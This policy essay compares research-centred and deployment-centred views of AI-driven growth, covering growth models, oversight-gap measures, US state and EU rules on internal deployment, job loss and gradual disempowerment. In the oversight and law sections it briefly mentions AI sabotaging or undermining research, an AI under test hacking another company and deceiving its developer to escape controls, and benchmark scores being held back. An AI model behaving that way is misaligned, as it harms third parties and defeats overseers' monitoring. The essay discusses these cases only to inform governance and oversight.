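In this simple model, automating another percentage point of research moves the economy towards the threshold in proportion to r, and automating another point of ordinary work does so in proportion to two-thirds. Automating research therefore matters more than automating ordinary work if r is above two-thirds, and less if it is below. The two sides could agree on the model and still disagree about which kind of automation matters more, because they have in mind fields of research with different values of r. The table, however, treats all research as a single activity.

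### The six-year simulation

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models separate fields of research in which progress in one can speed up progress in others. Better chips, for example, speed up research on AI software as well as ordinary production. The model includes a technological loop running through the research fields and an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. The paper derives a condition under which the two loops together overcome diminishing returns. When that condition is met, growth is "explosive", meaning that its rate keeps rising.

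To check the condition, one needs to know the share of income that goes to workers, how quickly ideas get harder to find in each field of technology, and the share of tasks automated in each sector. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, describe three results:

- If AI automates the same share of tasks in every sector, growth becomes explosive when that share reaches 13 per cent.
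- Automating 8 per cent is enough to double steady growth.
- Automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring explosive growth as automating a task in the production of final goods.

The 13 per cent threshold is close to the figure in the last row of the table above, for a similar reason. Chip research has had an unusually high r in the past, so a model that gives chips a large role needs little automation elsewhere. If chip-making is approaching physical limits, as many experts think, the true threshold could be much higher.

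In their best-known simulation, AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the tasks in other sectors, and output reaches infinity within six years. Economists call this a singularity, which again means only that growth keeps accelerating. The result gives some support to the research-centred view, since AI does very little work outside software research. But the simulation starts with software research already fully automated and does not address how long that will take. The 5 per cent could also matter more than it seems, because if r for software is close to 1, as most estimates suggest, a small boost from chip research and higher output might determine whether progress fades or accelerates.

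Davidson and colleagues say that the speed depends on how far the economy is past the threshold. An economy only just past it could take many decades to reach the singularity.

The same economists have written much of this literature, and their models agree partly because they use the same building blocks. Korinek is also one of the two reviewers, and Halperin and Trammell worked on Cunningham's paper. Korinek did this research before taking leave from the University of Virginia to work at Anthropic.

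### Tasks that stay with people

The 13 per cent threshold and the six-year simulation assume that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1, which means that more of one task can always make up for a shortage of another. Davidson and colleagues cite a 2026 working paper by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which it can't. In that paper, each additional AI worker raises output by less, because the economy runs short of the work only people can do, and growth from AI gradually declines.

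Trammell and Korinek describe a model of this kind, based on earlier work by Jones and others. Suppose machines do half of all tasks, people do the other half, and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5. When there are as many machines as workers, 1 per cent more machines raises output by 0.5 per cent. With ten times as many machines, the gain falls to 0.09 per cent, and with a hundred times as many, to 0.01 per cent. Even unlimited machines would only double output from its level when there were as many machines as workers. At an elasticity of 1, the gain would stay at 0.5 per cent however many machines there were.

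The limit rises when machines take over more tasks, because workers can then concentrate on the ones that remain. In this model, the highest output possible is

number of workers ÷ (share of tasks left to people)²

Halving the share left to people therefore quadruples the limit. If machines halve that share every 50 years, and firms build enough machines to keep up, output can grow by 2.8 per cent a year. If they halve it every ten years, output can grow by 15 per cent a year, and if they halve it every two years, output can double annually. Growth keeps accelerating only if the share halves faster and faster or machines take over the last task. Davidson and colleagues agree that such bottlenecks are important, but find that explosive growth remains possible if AI automates new tasks quickly enough.

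The model fits the past fairly well. In two centuries machines have taken over farming, weaving and calculation, yet growth per person in the richest countries has stayed near 2 per cent a year. AI would break the pattern only by automating tasks much faster than earlier machines did, and we can't tell from present data whether it will. Trammell and Korinek warn that people who extrapolate from today's occupational surveys may underestimate how far off full automation is, because new and often more complex jobs keep appearing. They add that this can't go on for ever, since people have a finite set of abilities, and a machine that had all of them could do the new jobs too.

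Hard-to-automate tasks are a problem for both views, because research has them too. But if the last tasks left to people are mostly physical, such as nursing and construction, better software would do little to relieve the labor shortage until robots improved and spread. Total output would then depend heavily on deployment, even if research had made the robots possible.

### What GATE includes and leaves out

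Epoch AI's GATE model allows for such bottlenecks. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett are among the nine people who built it. According to *GATE* (2025), it works as a cycle:

1. Investment pays for chips and for research that improves chips and AI software. The model multiplies the amount of computing by the efficiency of the software to get "effective compute".
2. More effective compute for training lets AI do a larger share of tasks. More for running the trained models provides more digital workers for those tasks.
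3. Digital workers, people and other capital together produce output.
4. Part of the output pays for the next round of investment.

Computing power therefore drives the forecasts. Users can change how much computing power full automation would need, how easily AI can replace human labour, the returns to research and how much it costs to build quickly. They can also choose whether displaced workers all move to the remaining tasks or leave work permanently, which affects how soon a shortage of human labour slows growth.

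The basic version of the model probably makes growth too fast because it assumes that a single planner invests for the whole economy and knows in advance what AI will be able to do. The planner can start building before the returns arrive, whereas real investors have to guess. An optional setting makes the planner uncertain and lets it learn from events, and the model's designers expect this to slow investment and automation. Another setting makes the planner undervalue research whose benefits go to other people.

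GATE models AI progress as depending on computing and research, and leaves out shortages of good data. If Patel and Reed are right that AI must learn many jobs by doing them, GATE overstates how quickly AI could automate the economy. The tasks in GATE differ in how much computing they need, but the model doesn't distinguish physical from cognitive work or allow for new tasks.

GATE's most important omission for the wider dispute is technological progress outside AI. It contains no discoveries in medicine, materials or energy, with or without AI's help, so it probably understates growth. It also can't compare the value of automating science with that of automating ordinary work. Its default forecast of full automation in 10 to 15 years shows how spending on AI could pay for itself, but is not evidence that most of the gains would come from outside research.

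### Three loops in one condition

Cunningham and colleagues build a smaller model that keeps the loops separate, so a reader can see how much each contributes. Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration is that three numbers add up to more than 1:

- software loop = a × c ÷ β
- loop through training compute and data = y × (t + d)
- loop through experimental and inference compute = c × y × e ÷ β

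Inference compute is the computing power that runs the AI researchers. As before, β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find, and the other letters are elasticities:

| Letter | What rises by 1 per cent | What improves as a result |
|---|---|---|
| a | AI's capability | The flow of software improvements |
| c | Software efficiency | AI's capability |
| y | AI's capability | Output, or an AI company's revenue |
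| t | Training compute | AI's capability |
| d | Data | AI's capability |
| e | Experimental and inference compute | The flow of software improvements |

The following values are illustrative and do not come from data. Let β, c and t be 1, a and e be 0.6, d be 0.4 and y be 0.25. Then:

1. the software loop is 0.6 × 1 ÷ 1 = 0.6;
2. the loop through training compute and data is 0.25 × (1 + 0.4) = 0.35;
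3. the loop through experimental and inference compute is 1 × 0.25 × 0.6 ÷ 1 = 0.15.

Each loop would fade on its own, but they sum to 1.1, so together they accelerate. If better AI added nothing to output, y would be 0 and only the software loop would remain, at 0.6. If AI were useless for research, a would be 0 and the economic loops would add up to only 0.5. The acceleration in this example needs both channels, so neither the research-centred nor the deployment-centred account would be complete.

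The economic loop through training can also work without better software, because higher output can pay for ever larger training runs. This assumes that computing power and data grow in step with output, which wouldn't happen if chip factories couldn't expand fast enough.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate only the software loop, at a little under 0.6 for Anthropic, but their other figures allow a rough estimate of what the economic loops would have to add. If computing makes up two-thirds of research spending and extra data bring no gain, each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise a company's revenue by about 4 per cent. Revenue at AI companies has roughly tripled each year, and Anthropic took more than a year to gain the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Each point therefore came with at least 7 per cent more revenue, which is above the required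 4 per cent.

But the calculation is biased towards acceleration. Some of the revenue came from customers finding new uses for models they already had, and some computing power came from taking a larger share of the world's chips, which can't continue indefinitely. The 0.6 is also probably too high. If each index point raises research effort by only 3 per cent, the software loop contributes only 0.2, and revenue would have to rise by about 7 per cent per point. An AI company might already be close to accelerating through research and sales together, even though neither would be enough alone.

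### How fast each loop turns

A sum above 1 shows that growth would accelerate, but not how soon anyone would notice. In the simplest equation of this kind, the time until growth becomes infinite is

1 ÷ (starting growth rate × amount by which the sum exceeds 1)

With a sum of 1.1, an economy growing at 3 per cent a year would take 333 years to explode. If software efficiency is tripling each year, the same sum gives about nine years. This difference in speed probably explains much of the gap between the six-year simulation and economies that take decades to explode.

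Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the software loop, but don't give times. The estimates below come from the research and forecasts described so far, and those for the slower loops are the least certain.

| Loop | What each round requires | Rough speed |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Improving a model and putting it to work on research | Weeks to months a round; efficiency has been doubling about every six months |
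| AI revenue into computing | Selling a better model, then renting chips or building data centres | Months for rented chips, years for new sites; the world's stock of AI chips has been doubling every seven months |
| Chip technology | Designing better chips and building the lines to make them | Years, and perhaps decades for a new way of making chips |
| Chip production and robots | Building factories, power stations and more robots | 5 to 20 years to build up |
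| Whole economy | Firms adopting AI, then reinvesting the extra output | Years; output doubles in just under four years at 20 per cent growth |

Forethought thinks the software loop, which is the fastest, is also the least likely to accelerate on its own. If it can, AI could advance a long way before the slower loops completed a round. If it depends on the other loops for new chips, data and revenue, it would slow towards their pace. The acceleration would then take years, alongside rising sales and construction.

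## What each view implies for safety and governance

The two views expect different feedback loops to dominate, so they also differ on how much warning the public would get, who would gain power, where harm would first arise and how long governments would have to respond.

| | If automated research matters most | If ordinary use matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Warning for the public | Little, unless companies report their internal use of AI | A series of visible job losses |
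| Who gains power | A few AI companies, and governments able to direct them | Owners of AI and machines, holders of useful data, countries with large industries |
| Where harm first arises | Inside AI companies, from systems not yet on sale | In workplaces, labour markets and public services |
| Time to adapt | Months to a few years | Several years to several decades |

Job losses would make AI a political issue, but they would reveal little about the most advanced systems, including whether AI companies can still control them. Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on automated research, so the public has had more warning about it than the worst scenarios assume. But the companies published these figures voluntarily and could stop, and Chan and colleagues call the coverage incomplete and uneven.

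The same authors argue that checks on power work only while nobody can think and act far better than everyone else. After an intelligence explosion, a state could turn a small lead in military research into a decisive one, and a rival that expected this might attack first. Within a country, leaders who had automated important state functions would need fewer people's cooperation to seize or keep power. This last danger doesn't depend on automated research, because a government that bought ordinary AI systems for its tax offices and police would also have fewer officials who could refuse an illegal order.

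Chan and colleagues recount that in 2026, systems that AI companies were still testing internally caused harm outside those companies. Rules that take effect when a company releases a model therefore come too late for some harms. The 2026 harm also weakens the assumption that if most of AI's value comes from ordinary use, most of the danger will too. It doesn't contradict Erdil and Barnett's forecast, which concerns growth and jobs. Nor does it show that AI research will keep accelerating, since a model can break into computers without being able to build a better model.

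Time matters most where defence takes longer than attack. In computer security both sides work digitally, so AI could speed up both. In biology, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to patients. The order of discoveries matters too, since a model that can help make a virus may arrive before anyone knows how to stop people misusing it.

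### Visibility, steering and preparation

Chan and colleagues set three priorities for policymakers: find out how far companies have automated AI research, develop ways to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion, and prepare society for its effects. They want this work to begin now because an explosion would move faster than normal lawmaking.

To make automation visible, governments would require companies to report standard figures to officials and independent auditors. Companies would break down their research spending, which would help outsiders estimate the returns to research effort, and report the share of research contributions that AI makes, which would help outsiders notice an explosion as it began. They would also report how they decide to use an AI research system more widely, how they supervise it, and what has gone wrong. At frontier companies, outsiders might also test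 each system before staff could use it, or work permanently inside the company, as government inspectors do at American nuclear power stations.

Steering automated research would give governments some control over its pace. They could let a company continue only if it monitored the research well, or limit how much more capable its systems could become in a given period. They could also agree procedures with data centres for pausing particular research work, and require companies to test some systems on networks with no outside connection.

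A limit on capability would be hard to enforce. If officials measured capability with benchmarks, a company could hold back its scores. If only one country imposed the limit, companies elsewhere could take the lead. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to develop ways to verify agreements between states. They also recognise that a government could abuse such powers by slowing every company except one it favoured.

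Some of their proposals for steering would appeal to people who doubt an explosion will come. Governments could offer prizes, computing power or promises to buy the results, so that companies use AI to work on safety or on treatments for neglected diseases. Rival states could share incident reports and run war games to find out where an explosion might lead to conflict.

Governments would prepare emergency plans for mass job losses, international instability and loss of control over AI. Officials would learn to use AI safely so that government could respond faster. To protect citizens from their own government, the law could require government AI systems to obey legal limits, and officials could publish the systems' instructions. Journalists and campaigners would need access to AI good enough to help them detect and challenge unlawful uses.

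### Measuring the oversight gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a study of what companies could measure, defines the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Suppose AI and people together make 1,000 changes to a company's software each week, and 20 engineers can each check 50, so every change is checked. If AI raises output to 8,000 changes and better tools double the checking rate, 6,000 changes go unchecked each week. Whether this is dangerous depends on how many of those changes contain mistakes and how serious those mistakes are.

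Automating research could also make oversight easier. AI agents keep detailed logs, and a company can monitor them continuously, which human staff would not accept. Agents that take over routine work could leave researchers more time for checking, though they might spend it building more capable models instead.

The study proposes 14 measures. The table describes seven of them.

| Measure | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
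|---|---|---|
| AI's scores on research tasks, with safety work counted separately | Whether AI is improving faster at building models than at making them safe | Tests leave out vague goals and long projects |
| Share of research spending that goes on computing | Whether machines are replacing staff | Chip prices and salaries also affect it |
| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | How far AI influences research plans and releases | It relies on surveys of staff |
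| Faults in AI-made work, grouped by how closely people checked it | Whether the checking is good enough | A company must keep track of the checking behind each piece of work |
| Experiments in which researchers tell an AI to sabotage work | Whether the company's monitoring would catch it | They don't show how often an AI would do this unprompted |
| Real attempts by AI to undermine research | How much supervision AI needs | The company must notice them and agree on what counts |
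| List of actions AI may take without approval | How much authority AI has | Staff may not follow the list |

The measures are more informative together. If managers let AI make more of the high-stakes decisions while its fault rate was rising, that would be worse than either change alone.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments confidentially collect four measures: AI's use in high-stakes decisions, its attempts to undermine research, how companies divide their computing power, and computing's share of research spending. To protect trade secrets, they suggest, governments might collect these as industry totals. But an industry total could hide the one company that matters most in the research-centred scenario. If four companies have automated 10 per cent of their research and a fifth has automated 80 per cent, the average is only 24 per cent.

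Those who expect wide use to matter more would track different skills. Erdil and Barnett, in their essay for Epoch AI, think it will probably be more important to measure how well AI browses the internet, uses office software and does ordinary professional tasks than how well it does research. These scores would give workers and employment ministries better warning of job losses, though evidence from real workplaces is needed to show whether jobs are disappearing.

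### Internal use and the law

An AI company's internal models can be more dangerous than the versions it sells. Staff often use "helpful-only" models, which don't refuse harmful requests (Kwon and Casper, 2026, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*). An internal system may also be able to change the company's code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. Customers, journalists and competitors can examine a released model but usually can't see an internal one.

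California law covers both internal and external use of AI models. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a company must publish a report on a new model when it makes the model available to a third party, but not when it only uses the model internally. A large developer, meaning one with yearly revenue above $500 million that trains models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, must also publish a safety framework that covers internal use. It must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, normally every three months.

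New York and Illinois have adopted similar rules. According to *The RAISE Act* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026), New York's frameworks must cover catastrophic risk from internal use. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and also requires large developers to register with the state, so officials will know which companies to watch.

The Illinois law adds a yearly independent audit, which neither of the other two states requires, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). As passed by the state Senate, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gave auditors access to unredacted documents and barred developers from tying an auditor's pay to the result. But auditors would check whether a company had met the law's requirements, including following its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

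The table compares the three states with the European Union. Its EU entries rely on Kwon and Casper's reading of the AI Act and the accompanying code of practice.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | Public report | Public report | Public report | Detailed report to regulators |
| Internal use | Published framework and confidential summaries | The same | The same | Probably covered, but with less detail |
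| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Reporting required, including before release |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Yearly, from 2028 | Regulators can request more documents |

The EU's AI Act applies when a company puts a system into service, which includes supplying one for its own use. Kwon and Casper therefore think the Act applies to most internal use within the EU. They also think its exemption for scientific research would not cover an AI that speeds up development of commercial models. But important boundaries remain untested, and a system used only in a company's American offices may fall outside the Act. Regulators would also learn less about an internal system, because the detailed reports are due when a company puts a model on the market.

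The laws cover internal use as well as release, but they leave large gaps on internal use. The state laws refer to using a model "extensively internally" without defining "extensively". A company also decides for itself which changes to a model are large enough to report. If it assesses a model in January and retrains it a little every day in February, the model could be much more capable by March even though no single change seemed to need a report. The state receives summaries without the underlying test data, so it can't easily check them.

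The definition of a serious incident also excludes some harmful behavior. Suppose an AI under test in California breaks into another company's computers and does $5 million of damage but hurts nobody. This is far below the law's threshold for catastrophic harm, which is death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion of damage. The developer would have to report it only if the AI had also deceived the developer to escape its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Senate's version of the Illinois bill used the same definition. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the faster Illinois deadline, but a faster deadline doesn't help if the incident is outside the definition.

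Federal agencies may also try to overturn the state laws. An executive order from President Trump directs them to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A federal bill introduced in September 2025 would let officials demand a developer's code and model weights, but they would first have to know that an internal model existed. The bill's ban on unapproved models would apply only when a model left the company's custody.

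Even laws without these gaps might be too slow. The first audits under Illinois's law are due about 18 months after it passed. Chan and colleagues think AI could progress at ten times today's rate after full automation, in which case 18 months would bring as much progress as 15 years would now.

### Job loss and resilience

In their Epoch AI essay, Erdil and Barnett expect public opinion to change profoundly before AI greatly speeds up economic growth or medical progress, because waves of automation will already have put many people out of work. They advise policymakers not to assume that opinion will stay the same. If they are right, voters may support much stronger regulation than governments now consider possible. But anger over lost jobs might lead to rules that protect accountants or drivers without restricting AI research.

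They advise people to prepare for AI to take over jobs gradually over several years or even decades, but they don't propose policies for those who lose work. Retraining works if the new job lasts, but a bookkeeper who spends two years training as a paralegal may find that AI can do that job too. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that faster AI progress could displace workers more quickly than they can retrain. Wage insurance, which pays part of the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job, doesn't require predicting which occupations will survive, but it does require that there are other jobs to take. If there are too few, governments would need to provide an income or give people part ownership of AI and machines.

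Paying for this could be difficult because most governments rely heavily on taxes on wages. Suppose the government of the imaginary country, where wages are 60 per cent of income, taxes wages at 30 per cent and income from capital at 15. It collects 24 per cent of national income. If AI halves the share of income that goes to wages, the government collects only 19.5 per cent, just when more people need help. Output would have to rise by almost a quarter for revenue to recover, unless the government taxed capital more heavily. Rapid growth could raise output that much, but if job losses came first, the government would have to borrow or raise taxes.

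In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case for gradual adaptation. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society because organisations had to learn how to use them. They argue that AI policy should centre on resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email often can't tell whether the person asking is a marketer or a fraudster. Email filters and browsers are better placed to stop the fraud, and they work whichever model wrote the message.

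"AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, opposes policies that would restrict powerful AI to a few trusted companies. It argues that such policies would concentrate power, leave everyone exposed if one of those companies failed, and give defenders less practice with the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor hold a view related to Erdil and Barnett's, but they doubt that AI will break so sharply with the past.

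The argument for resilience is weakest if AI research does accelerate, because resilience takes time to build. A company can update an email filter in hours, but nobody can build a vaccine factory or replace a country's old hospital computers that fast. Still, Chan and colleagues also propose several measures that supporters of resilience favour, including better defences against misuse. People who disagree about how fast AI will advance can therefore still agree on measures such as replacing insecure hospital computers.

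### Losing influence gradually

Slow change may not be safe either. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their future without a sudden explosion or a rebellious AI. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes, fight, vote and create.
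2. Firms and governments replace people with AI because it is cheaper or better, and those that refuse fall behind.
3. As the dependence weakens, so does the pressure on these institutions to serve people.
4. A loss of influence in one area spreads to others, for instance when firms that no longer need workers use their wealth to change the law.

A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing workers has reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content. If its revenue came mainly from automated firms, it would have less reason to do so, much as some oil-rich governments have needed little from their citizens. The analogy has limits, since Norway remains democratic despite its oil wealth, but Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil.

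People would keep their votes and could use them to tax AI firms or spread ownership of those firms more widely. The argument also doesn't show how fast people's influence would decline, or whether AI might help citizens organise against that decline. It is persuasive because each replacement of people with AI may look sensible. Patients may prefer a faster AI diagnosis, and taxpayers may prefer a cheaper office run by AI, so they might not object until there was little they could do.

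Kulveit and colleagues suggest monitoring how much influence people still have, limiting AI's influence where it becomes excessive, and strengthening people's means of control. One useful figure to monitor would be the share of national income that goes to wages. An audit of an AI company's internal research wouldn't detect this kind of decline in people's influence.

### Reed's case against the focus on internal use

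Reed thinks the growing attention to internal deployment and automated AI research may well be misplaced. He doubts that an isolated company could develop general superintelligence, so he wants policymakers to pay more attention to who controls the data AI needs to learn from.

He argues that owners of detailed records of economic activity have far more power than they realise. He says that Ukraine is already using its data as leverage, and that Europe, which he doubts will ever build superintelligence, has rich scientific and industrial data. A hospital or manufacturer could ask for money, cheaper AI or a say in how the developer uses the resulting model.

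This leverage depends on how easily a developer can find the same data elsewhere. If 100 hospitals have similar records and the developer needs only five, each hospital knows that another will probably accept a lower price. The hospitals could ask for much more by negotiating together, though competition law might prevent this. A country with records that nobody else has is in a stronger position. The leverage would also weaken if AI learned to do more with less data, or if a few thousand copies of an AI could learn most of what there is to know about a job.

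Reed also suggests that AI companies may take over one industry at a time. A developer could open its own law firm, for example, and get the data directly instead of persuading existing firms to share it. Such takeovers could concentrate power even if AI improved only through wide use, and lawyers might lose their jobs to a new competitor before their employers had learned to use AI. Reed thinks people should start working out when such takeovers would be desirable.

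Reed's advice on internal use is weaker than his argument about data. He accepts that AI can become very good at coding without being used across the economy, and such a system could also be good at hacking. An AI company would need supervision if its unreleased model could attack power stations, even if that model could never run a business. His argument is a reason to pay more attention to data and competition, but not a reason to stop inspecting AI companies.

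### Policies under uncertainty

Governments have to choose policies before they know which view is right. The next table sorts the main proposals by what would happen if each view were right.

| Measure | If automated research matters most | If ordinary use matters most | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential reports and audits of internal use | Give officials their earliest warning | Can still catch dangerous systems before release | Useful under both |
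| Incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | Bring hidden failures to light | Help firms avoid one another's mistakes | Useful under both |
| Better defences against hacking and disease | Reduce the harm from sudden advances | Reduce everyday misuse | Useful under both |
| Safe use of AI by government | Speeds up emergency decisions | Improves public services | Useful under both, with legal limits |
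| Procedures for pausing research in data centres | May be the only brake that is fast enough | Have little use | Useful under one |
| Wage insurance, income support and wider ownership | May be too slow or too small | Help people through years of change | Useful mainly under one |
| Joint bargaining by owners of data | Has little effect on AI research | Gives more people a share of the gains | Useful mainly under one |
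| An immediate limit on AI progress | Could prevent a loss of control | Delays higher incomes and better medicine | Harmful if ordinary use matters most |
| Restricting the best models to a few companies | Keeps dangerous abilities from attackers | Concentrates power and weakens defenders | Harmful if ordinary use matters most |
| Banning AI from offices to protect jobs | May free chips for research | Slows job losses but also growth | Harmful if automated research matters most |
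| Waiting for large job losses before regulating | Leaves governments too late to act | Avoids premature rules | Harmful if automated research matters most |

Even the measures that suit both views have drawbacks. Audits could expose trade secrets and might be expensive for smaller developers, which is one reason the state laws reserve their strictest duties for large companies. Confidential reports give officials private information they could misuse. Government use of AI could speed up the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, unless courts and legislatures also had good systems for checking what ministries did.

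An immediate limit on AI progress is the hardest case to judge. Suppose wide use of AI would raise output by 10 per cent, and a limit would delay this by a year, at a cost of a tenth of one year's output. Suppose also that a catastrophe would destroy the equivalent of 50 years' output. The limit is then worth its cost if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe by more than 0.1 ÷ 50, or 0.2 percentage points. Erdil puts the chance of a tenfold speed-up in software at 10 per cent. If the limit averts catastrophes only when that speed-up happens, it would need to avert a catastrophe in more than one in 50 of those cases.

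This calculation leaves out people who would die without a treatment that AI could have helped to find, so the limit may be harder to justify than it looks. A limit might also fail to improve safety if it let a less careful company or country take the lead. Barnett, who favours faster AI development, would put the reduction in risk below the threshold, while those who expect a dangerous software explosion would put it far above. The dispute between the two views therefore matters a great deal for this measure, though it hardly matters for incident reports.

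Banning office AI to protect jobs could backfire if the research-centred view is right, because AI companies could move computing from customers to research. If Anthropic moved all its paying customers' computing, its research computing would rise by about two-fifths, going by its spending in the first half of 2026. It would also lose the revenue that pays for new chips, so the increase might last only as long as investors kept funding the company. Meanwhile, other organisations would get less practice with the AI they needed to understand.

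Restricting particular abilities of the best models, such as help with designing a virus, may make sense even if restricting AI in general does not. This would leave most ordinary uses alone and keep the most dangerous tools from people who might misuse them. Someone would still have to decide which abilities were dangerous enough to restrict, and hospitals and security teams might need the same abilities for defence.

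Preparing a measure is much less disruptive than using it. A government can agree with data centres on a procedure for pausing automated research before any pause is needed, and it can write rules for income support that take effect only when employment falls by a set amount. Chan and colleagues recommend preparing measures in advance and activating them as evidence emerges. Someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is unlikely could accept that approach and still oppose a limit today.

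It is hard to choose a trigger for a pause and decide who measures it. If the trigger were how much AI had sped up a company's research, the company would have a strong reason to report a low figure. METR has questioned Anthropic's assessment, but it had to rely on data the company chose to share. A public inspector would need a legal right to see the data, and the Illinois audits will not begin until 2028.
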